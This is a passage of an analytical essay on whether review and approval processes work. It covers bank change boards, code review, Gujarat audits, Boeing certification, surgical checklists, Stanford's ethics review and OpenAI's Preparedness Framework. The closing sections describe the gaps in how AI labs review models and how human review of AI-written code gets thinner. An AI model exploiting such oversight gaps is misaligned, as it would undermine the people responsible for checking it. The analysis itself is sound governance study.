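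Someone then entered a wrong setting. The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits, so money seemed to be missing from the accounts of almost 960,000 customers, and about 160,000 of them could not make payments. While repairing the fault, staff delayed another 2.1 million payments, and some customers' cash deposits appeared twice. The bank took until 4 May to resolve the technical errors. The regulator fined it 850 million kronor.

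The board might not have noticed the wrong setting, because its members would have reviewed the request and the mistake occurred when someone carried it out. But the bank's process also required them to consider whether the timing was suitable and what would happen if the change failed. In this case the recovery plan may have been worth more than the approval. Swedbank itself said that skipping the process had probably slowed its analysis of the incident and made the effects worse.

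Swedbank was not in a great hurry either, since the EU had adopted the sanctions in February and the bank's report was not due until 27 May, a month after the change. The bank argued that it had adequate policies and controls that normally worked well, with several layers of staff and outside auditors checking compliance. Finansinspektionen replied that none of these controls had caught the missing approval. Employees could make the change without going through the process, as later happened at xAI when its chatbot's instructions were changed. Swedbank afterwards began building a function into the system to ensure that staff followed the process. That should work better than another audit, because an audit finds an unapproved change only after it has gone live.

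We know about this unapproved change because it failed so badly. If the setting had been right, the change might have gone unnoticed, and the engineers would have learned that they could do without the board. Counting only the disasters would therefore make skipping approval look rarer than it is and more dangerous than it usually is.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from surveys of people who build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people about their teams, including how often each team released changes, how long a finished change took to go live, how long the team needed to restore service after a failure, and its change failure rate. DORA then used a statistical method to sort teams with similar results into four groups, from low to elite performers.

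DORA found that respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that such approval went with fewer failures. This matched the result of an earlier survey with over 9,200 responses. According to Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014), that survey showed that outside approval greatly affected the speed of delivery compared with peer review, but did almost nothing for stability. Forsgren, Humble and Kim, who worked on the surveys, call outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" in their book *Accelerate* (2018), as quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (2021).

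The finding about speed is plausible, since a finished change waits a week on average for a board that meets every two weeks. But two of the four measures that define a low performer are about speed, so a team whose board delays every release by a month can move towards the bottom group even if it has no more failures than before.

The finding about failures is weaker than it sounds, partly because respondents reported their change failure rate in broad ranges. The lowest range was 0–15%, which includes both the 3.8% rate for major changes at British firms and the 1.6% rate for all changes. A board could more than halve a bank's failures without changing the bank's answer to DORA. Respondents were also estimating from memory, and people may not be good judges of their own systems. Most firms told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess and approve major changes, but Osborne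 Clarke thought the FCA's wider findings did not support that confidence.

Boards also did no worse than other practices on this measure in the earlier survey. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* found that the change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice, including automated testing. Few developers would conclude from this that testing is useless, so the measure was probably too crude to detect the effects of any one practice. If so, its failure to detect a benefit from boards tells us little.

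The direction of causation is also unclear. DORA itself notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so firms with fragile systems will tend to have more boards. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 50 have fragile systems, where 10% of changes fail, and 50 have sound systems, where 4% fail. After outages, 40 of the fragile firms and 10 of the sound ones set up boards. If the boards achieve nothing, the firms with boards will average 8.8% failures and the rest 5.2%. If the boards prevent about two-fifths of failures, both groups will average 5.2%, and a survey would find no link between boards and failures despite the boards' benefit.

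The bias could also run the other way. A careful firm may both set up a board and test its software thoroughly, and the board would then get credit for the effect of the tests. DORA controlled for industry, company size and respondents' experience, none of which measures how fragile a firm's systems were before it set up its board.

DORA's sample also leans towards one side of the argument. DORA recruited people through email lists, social media and its own and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It says the sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach in which the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together and release often. Many supporters of DevOps consider boards outdated. There was a link between change approvals and delivery performance in DORA's statistical model, but the support for it was weaker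 than for most of the model's other links.

### Larger releases and harder repairs

DORA's explanation of how approvals might cause harm is more convincing than the correlation. If every release needs a board's approval, a team will save up its changes and release many at once. When something breaks, the team has to work out which change was responsible. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation, in which more approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, and these lead to more failures.

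Suppose a team finishes 35 small changes between meetings, and each has a 2% chance of causing a fault. If it releases them one at a time, 2% of its releases will fail. If it waits for the board and releases them together, the chance that the release contains at least one fault is:

1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 51%

The team expects about 0.7 faults either way. But a fault in the large release is harder to find, and removing it may mean also withdrawing 34 changes that were probably fine. The changes may also interfere with one another in ways nobody has tested.

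This arithmetic also raises a problem for DORA's measure. In 2019 the typical low performer released at most once a month and reported that 46–60% of changes failed, while the other three groups reported 0–15%. If respondents counted a whole release as one change, bundling alone could produce a gap that large, even if the code was equally good. A team would still lose time and have larger outages because of the board, but it might be wrong to expect far fewer faults if it got rid of the board.

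Other surveys had similar results to DORA's, though they asked slightly different questions. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending all changes to a board did not correlate with better availability, better business results or a lower failure rate. This finding covers boards that review every change, including trivial ones, and doesn't show whether reviewing only the riskiest changes helps. Forrester also found that effective change management correlated strongly with availability, but this may be partly circular because people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their process effective. It warned against citing DORA's work as proof that firms need no change process. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* associates effective change management with automated testing and less rigid, less manual approval.

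A firm could get better evidence from its own records. Suppose it gives every change a risk score from 1 to 100 and sends those above 60 to the board. Changes that score 59 and 61 should be about equally dangerous, so if the board prevents failures, the failure rate should drop just above 60. The comparison would be invalid if teams understated risks to avoid review, but an unusual number of changes scoring 59 or 60 would reveal this. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the most dangerous changes, where a board might be most useful.

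On current evidence, the drawbacks of having a board approve every change probably outweigh the benefits at firms that can undo mistakes quickly. That condition limits how far the finding applies to releasing an AI model. DORA would keep the boards but have them coordinate teams, improve the process and make important business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to launch earlier. For individual changes, it recommends peer review and automatic limits that reviewers cannot override. For example, software could block any change that would raise storage costs above a set amount.

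### What colleagues find when they read code

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a colleague is much more likely than a board to learn enough to judge a change, because she probably knows the code and can read it instead of a description. But she shares the author's deadline and will soon need him to approve her own work, so she may be less willing to insist on a delay.

Reviewers find fewer serious faults than people often expect. Bacchelli and Bird interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified 570 code review comments for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Both groups said the main reason for review was to find defects, but fewer than one in six comments concerned a defect, and those were mostly about small, local mistakes. Suggestions for making the code clearer or tidier were more common. Bacchelli and Bird found that the hardest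 part of reviewing was understanding the change and the reasons for it. This suggests that reviewers who don't understand a change will comment on what they can see, such as the name of a variable. Ethics panels that spend their time on the consent form may be doing much the same.

Reviews have other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code through the team. The count of comments excludes mistakes that authors correct before a colleague sees them. A review that finds one serious fault among twenty trivial ones may still be worth the time, so a low share of defects among the comments does not by itself mean that review is box-ticking.

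The size of a change affects how well people review it. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects and found that the more files a change contained, the smaller the proportion of comments that were useful to its author. Reviewers of large changes may have been tired or overwhelmed, but they may also have had less to criticise, since a change that touches 40 files is often a simple renaming. Google keeps its changes small. In *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues examined nine million reviewed changes and found that the median change altered 24 lines. A reviewer can realistically read all of those, but she might skim a change of 2,000 lines and rely on the tests to catch what she misses.

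It is harder to establish whether review reduces the faults that reach users. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Coverage is the share of changes that somebody reviewed. Participation is how far the reviewers engaged, which they judged partly by whether anyone discussed the change and whether the reviewer had time to read it. They estimated that low coverage went with up to two extra defects in a component after release, and low participation with up to five. On these figures, careless review could do at least as much harm as leaving some changes unreviewed.

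The result has not held up well. Krutauz and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-release Defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied greatly with the other factors they included, and models without review measures predicted defects as well or better. A component's size and past defects mattered more. Review could still be useful, because teams may review their most troublesome components most carefully, just as firms with fragile systems may set up boards. But supporters of peer review lack the clear evidence of fewer failures that they demand of boards.

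### When AI writes the code

Peer review depends on a rough balance between the time people spend writing code and the time they spend reading it. AI tools have upset that balance by making code much quicker to write. Suppose a team has 10 hours a week for review and receives 30 pull requests, so each gets 20 minutes. If AI triples the number to 90, the team must either cut each review to less than seven minutes or add 60 requests to its backlog every week.

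In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers reported that AI-written pull requests had changed their workload and how they communicate with contributors. About 61% described low-effort AI-written submissions from newcomers as a problem, and 26% called them a major one. Before AI, writing a change usually took longer than reading it, which discouraged careless submissions. Now a newcomer can generate a change in a minute and submit it unread, which makes the reviewer the first person to try to understand it.

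DORA's recent results are consistent with reviewers falling behind. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and described AI as amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI increased how much teams delivered but often reduced stability. Hurried review could explain this, but so could code with more faults or the larger changes that AI makes easy to produce. The survey data are also self-reported, which raises the same doubts as it does for DORA's results on boards.

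Many developers now use AI to help with the reading as well. In a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 82% had used AI for review, and that 80% of those used it at least half the time. Nearly all respondents (93%) had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing. Among respondents who described how they handle AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid. This checking adds work, so a bot that leaves ten comments, two of them useful, may take up more of a reviewer's attention than it saves.

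An AI reviewer could still help where no person would have reviewed the change. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the author. If it catches 70% of the faults in AI-written changes, 30% will remain. But if both systems share a misunderstanding, such as a wrong idea of how a bank rounds interest, the reviewer may approve the resulting fault almost every time. Someone who knows the bank's rules would be more likely to catch it.

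Developers say they are more careful with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they were more likely to withhold approval from such a change when they remained uncertain. They put more weight on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations, and wanted to know which person took responsibility for the code. But their technical reasons for stopping a review, and the checks they said they would do, were much the same as for human-written code. The survey recorded what people say they do, and they may be less careful in practice when many requests are waiting.

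Records from GitHub, a website where developers share and review code, are less reassuring. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated pull requests (proposed code changes) with human-written ones in the same projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review. When they were reviewed, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and people often took part by giving an agent further instructions rather than by judging the change themselves. Human-written changes were more likely to be reviewed by people alone.

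The survey and the records can both be accurate. A developer who asks an agent for a change may read it carefully and merge it without leaving a comment, and GitHub would show no review. Many GitHub projects also belong to one person or have little at stake. A bank's developers presumably behave differently, and a company can require an approval before anyone merges a change. Still, Duma and colleagues warn against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight. A company could report that it reviews every change even if most of the reviewers are AI agents.

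Coding agents also make it harder to apply the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it herself, the log will list the agent as author and the engineer as approver, even though she was the only person involved and wanted the change to go through.

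## What has been shown to make reviewers look harder?

Most studies of software review compare firms that chose their own procedures, so a firm's problems could just as easily be the cause of its procedures as the result. A better test is to assign procedures at random and have the results measured independently. Economists did this with pollution auditors in western India. The evidence for other remedies is weaker, but some of it concerns reviews more like those inside companies and universities.

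### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

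*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories looked for auditors who would give them good results. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the board never used them. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the Gujarat High Court decided in 2010 to keep the programme and ordered the board to use the data.

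By then the board was testing an alternative with Duflo and colleagues. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who paid, and how much | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A common pool, 45,000 rupees |
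| Repeat measurements | Very little checking | A random 20% of readings |
| What the auditor gained from accuracy | Nothing, and perhaps a lost client | In the second year, higher pay |

Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for this work, made the repeat measurements. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor. In the first year, the auditors knew about these visits but faced no reward or penalty based on them. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

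Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates (fine soot and dust in chimney gas), but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. An auditor inventing a reading has reason to choose one in that band, because it passes without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also reported readings in that band for some very clean plants, probably because writing down a pass was cheaper than measuring.

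Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with auditors putting 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest or more skilful people. An organisation that replaces its reviewers after a poorly done review may get the same result from their replacements.

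Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. It came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very high readings at plants under the old rules account for much of it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

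The board's enforcement habits probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant was more than ten times over. Better reports seem to have changed factories' behavior only where the board was likely to act on them.

### Which of the changes mattered?

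Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately and doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business, even when someone rechecks their readings. Assigning auditors at random does little good if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep making up readings.

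Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some indication of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it did not jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump, but the bonus is the obvious explanation.

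There is similarly tentative evidence that rechecking helps. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately if the colleges had recently made a surprise visit to one of their clients in that group. Recent visits made no difference at plants under the new rules, where auditors already expected them. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

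Rechecking a fifth of the work can be enough to expose somebody who cheats regularly. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one gets rechecked is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

Rechecking on this scale would still miss most individual errors, as Meta's audits of its automated decisions do, so it is better at changing the reviewer's behaviour than at catching each error. It also depends on the reviewer not knowing which items will be rechecked. A factory's emissions vary from week to week, so one mismatch would prove little, and the bonus scheme therefore averaged the differences across several pollutants.

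A second person with the same equipment can check a pollution reading. Many internal reviews instead produce a judgement that nobody can check by measuring again, such as whether a study's risks are reasonable. Organisations can still recheck the factual parts, such as whether an app sends location data to another company. For the rest, they could use seeded tests. Duflo and colleagues mention Rahman's theoretical argument for something similar, in which an employer secretly changes the thing under inspection and sees whether the inspector reports the change.

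The trial is the best experimental evidence for the worry about fee-paid ethics boards, but it concerned outside auditors rather than colleagues. A study of a credit rating agency by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, is closer to the case of reviewers inside one organisation. It found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than its business-oriented team, which rated them, and that the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. A company can't make its internal reviewers wholly independent of itself, but it can decide whether they depend on the people who want the deal.

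Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that two years may be too short to show whether the rules would become less effective, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. Plants could also still avoid the audit by not submitting a report. Roughly 30% submitted none in a typical year, and the new rules made no clear difference to this. Some of these plants had closed or were not eligible, while others accepted the risk of a penalty.

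In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state. J-PAL reports that factories pay a fixed price and that software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the board nor the auditors can influence the match. It gives no figures on whether the audits have stayed accurate.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. A congressional report quoted by AirInsight describes Boeing's "authorized representatives" as employees allowed to confirm on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its requirements. This arrangement makes sense because a Boeing engineer is more likely than a government official to understand a new flight-control system, and on Aghion and Tirole's account, a reviewer without that understanding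 would tend to accept Boeing's recommendation anyway. But the engineer depends on Boeing for her salary and career.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led automatic software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

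Business Jet Traveler reports that, in some of the cases the committee documented, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Asking these representatives to look harder would have achieved little, because they had already noticed the problems but had not told the FAA.

Boeing also didn't disclose that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, with catastrophic results. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but conceded that no rule had required it to share the result. An FAA reviewer could have followed every step of the procedure and still not known to ask about the test.

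Pressure on the representatives is harder to establish. Claims Journal (2020), citing the Transportation Department's inspector general, reports that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about potential undue pressure on staff who did this delegated work. The letters show only that the FAA suspected such pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer, Mr Kucera, who had to test engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". Even without a threat from a manager, someone in that position would be checking his own work.

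Using only government reviewers might not have been enough either. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over the FAA among the report's five main themes. In Gujarat, by contrast, the new rules took the choice of auditor away from both the factory and the board.

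Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff accepted this for the sake of argument, but replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be at fault. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that the FAA said its processes had consistently produced safe designs. The FAA has a point, because the same system of delegation approved many aircraft that did not crash, and investigators examined this one so closely only after it had. The case shows how a reviewer's finding can stay inside the company, but not how often that happens, or whether the FAA would have caught more dangers by doing all the work itself with fewer people who understood the design.

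### The surgical safety checklist

Some remedies leave reviewers in place but change what they must do. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items that the team goes through at set points in an operation. Before the first cut, for example, the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses confirm who the patient is and what they are about to do. The checklist is a very short internal review that a team performs on itself, and it has been both tested by enthusiasts and made compulsory.

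Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared patients before and after. Hospitals around the world then adopted it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, similarly compared patients at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

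| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | More than 7,600 patients | 109,341 operations before, 106,370 after |
| Complications | Fell from 11% to 7% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, no significant change |

The Hospitalist's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* gives the figures for the eight hospitals. For Ontario, the number of operations comes from Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*, the complication figures from Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, and the death figures from NEJM Journal Watch.

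Ontario's sample was big enough to rule out an effect like the earlier one. A death rate of 0.71% means about 780 deaths in the three months before, so a fall to 400 would have been obvious. Chance could have hidden a fall of less than about a tenth, or some 75 deaths. That improvement would still be worth having for something that takes a few minutes.

The first eight hospitals also had worse outcomes before the checklist. Their patients died about twice as often as Ontario's and had recorded complications nearly three times as often. If Ontario's surgeons already gave antibiotics on time and checked the patient's name, the checklist would have had less to correct. Part of the difference in complications may come from how they were counted, since Urbach and colleagues used administrative health data, which can miss problems that a researcher on the ward would notice.

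Neither study compared its hospitals with others that had not adopted the checklist. Staff at the eight hospitals knew they were in a safety study, and might have taken more care regardless of what the checklist contained.

Another explanation is that the teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the steps. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health raised this in an editorial accompanying the Ontario results. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises his doubts about hospitals' own claims of full compliance. Urbach and colleagues had asked each hospital when it adopted the checklist, but they couldn't tell from the date whether a surgeon stopped to talk or a nurse filled in the form alone. An observer in the operating theatre could compare the steps the team performed with the ones it ticked. Teams would probably perform more of the steps while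 being watched, so the gap would be wider on an ordinary day.

But skipped steps can't be the whole explanation. Patient Safety Solutions points out that deaths fell sharply in the first study even though those teams did not complete every item either. If partial use could nearly halve deaths there, it should have had some visible effect in Ontario. Perhaps the first teams also changed how they worked together when they adopted the checklist, and a province cannot order that change, or perhaps the first study overstated the benefit.

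Defenders of the checklist prefer the teamwork explanation. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, accept that introducing the checklist across whole populations has had uneven results, and argue that surgical teams must change their behaviour for it to work. They offered every hospital in South Carolina that performed surgery a twelve-part programme, in which a group of clinicians and executives at each hospital led the change. Because hospitals volunteered, those that joined may have been the most willing to improve, and a comparison with the others would have to allow for that.

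The evidence from Scotland is stronger. A study by Ramsay and colleagues, summarised in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered all admissions to acute hospitals from 2000 to 2014 and found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Their death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist, 0.069 a year during its introduction and 0.019 a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, which makes a general change in Scottish hospitals a less likely cause. But the checklist was introduced as part of a national safety programme, so, as in Gujarat, nobody can say how much of the benefit a hospital would get from the checklist alone.

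*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no steady pattern. In one American study of 6,935 operations, wound infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after bowel surgery and rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after heart surgery, though the rise could easily be due to chance. The overall death rate stayed at about 1%. A hospital that tracks this many outcomes can nearly always find one that improved.

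The same form could also produce very different results in other kinds of review. A privacy team that copies another company's questionnaire may not get the discussions that made it useful there.

### Withholding a grant until researchers have answered

A checklist before surgery comes too late to change much about the plan. Stanford University tried reviewing AI research much earlier, before researchers received funding. Ethics boards often decline to review such work because US rules direct them to protect a study's participants and not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying its results. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which they designed to fill this gap.

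Applicants to a Stanford AI funding programme had to describe the risks their project posed to society and what they would do about them. At first, many listed a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. The Ethics and Society Review therefore began to require specific steps to reduce each risk. At least two academics, one from the project's broad field and one from a different discipline, read each proposal that the programme wanted to fund. They wrote comments and scored their concern from 1 to 5, but did not show applicants the score. The programme did not release a grant until the review was complete, though it kept the final decision on funding.

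In the first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. The exchanges suggest that the review was more than a formality, even though nothing was rejected. One team wanted to detect stress at work, and promised in general terms to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would protect workers from an oppressive employer. After a meeting and another round of comments, the researchers agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This is a real commitment, although it doesn't stop an employer from building a version without the protections.

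For 26 of the 35 small grants, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 of these projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their design. The sample was small, and Stanford CASBS gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those the panel had not asked for a further response would do so only if the programme required it.

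Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of these described significant changes. One was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six had barely started their research and expected the review to affect it later. Five reported no changes, and the last said the review might have led to some if the data had not already been collected. That researcher's experience supports reviewing early, and suggests that for some projects even the grant application is too late.

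Some of the benefit came before the panel read anything. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues inventing bad uses for their technology, because they did not want to look foolish in front of the panel. This is direct, though anecdotal, evidence of fixes made before review, which an approval rate doesn't measure. Another engineer called the last round of questions "busy work" that would not change the research at all.

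Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no record of how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Researchers from outside the ESR's faculty conducted the interviews, but the ESR's founders helped write up the results. In Stanford Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein said he had expected researchers to complain about red tape. The lack of complaints is encouraging, but it may also reflect that most of them had to write only about a page. His colleague David Magnus thought the biggest challenge would be extending the review to many more proposals.

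Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that runs the grants, reports that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers. In one case, applicants who planned to predict which new chemicals are toxic realised that others could use their tool to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards. The applicants consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help. This is how a substantive review should work, but Stanford HAI chose the example and gives no figures on what happened to the projects after approval.

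The same gap affects the ethics reviews that AI conferences run on finished papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, a 2026 study of ethics flags across resubmissions, notes that NeurIPS, a leading conference, issued several conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds in 2021. It adds that earlier studies did not examine whether or how such reviews shape research.

Stanford could find out more at little expense. The ESR planned to ask for yearly updates from the projects it had reviewed, which would let someone check whether researchers had kept their promises. To test whether the panel itself makes a difference, Stanford could have every applicant write the statement but randomly choose which of the less worrying proposals also get comments from the panel. Outside experts who did not know which projects had received comments could then compare the two groups'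 later research.

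## How do frontier AI labs review a model before it is used?

An AI lab can review a model during training, before its own staff use it for ordinary work, and before the public gets access. The lab writes most of the rules for these reviews, although California and the European Union now require it to have such rules and publish some of them.

OpenAI has spread its rules over several documents. The main one is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

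### From test scores to a recommendation

The framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research, including research on the model itself). Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

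OpenAI's framework requires review of any deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It also includes agents that only staff will use, if they substantially advance what AI can do. A series of staff-only agents, each slightly better than the last, could therefore fall outside the framework.

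Before running its automated tests, OpenAI decides which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It also gives that version the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a way to make the same model perform better.

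The Safety Advisory Group reads the results in a Capabilities Report. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. The group considers the test scores but isn't bound by them, so it can discount a badly designed test, but it can also explain away an unwelcome result. Deciding in advance which scores would indicate that a model has crossed the threshold helps, because anyone who sees both the results and the group's conclusion can tell when the group needs to explain a mismatch.

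For a model that has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well those safeguards work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or narrower access. OpenAI asks the group to make its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible. OpenAI also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, because they can reuse earlier ones. Reuse saves a lot of repeated work, but a reviewer who relies on an earlier approval needs to check that it still holds for the new model.

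### How independent is the Safety Advisory Group?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms, and it can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI says this means the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. That is a reasonable precaution against a committee that never reaches a conclusion, but it also lets a launch proceed before the group has given any advice.

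In Gujarat, auditors became far more accurate when factories no longer chose them. Members of the Safety Advisory Group are likewise appointed by people whose launches they may delay, though the comparison is loose because they are company leaders rather than contractors looking for their next job.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, which gives them real power over the chief executive. But the committee can only use this power in time if it knows there is a decision to review. The framework provides for "visibility into processes" but does not require the leadership to alert the committee whenever they reject the group's advice. A simple rule requiring these alerts would add very little work.

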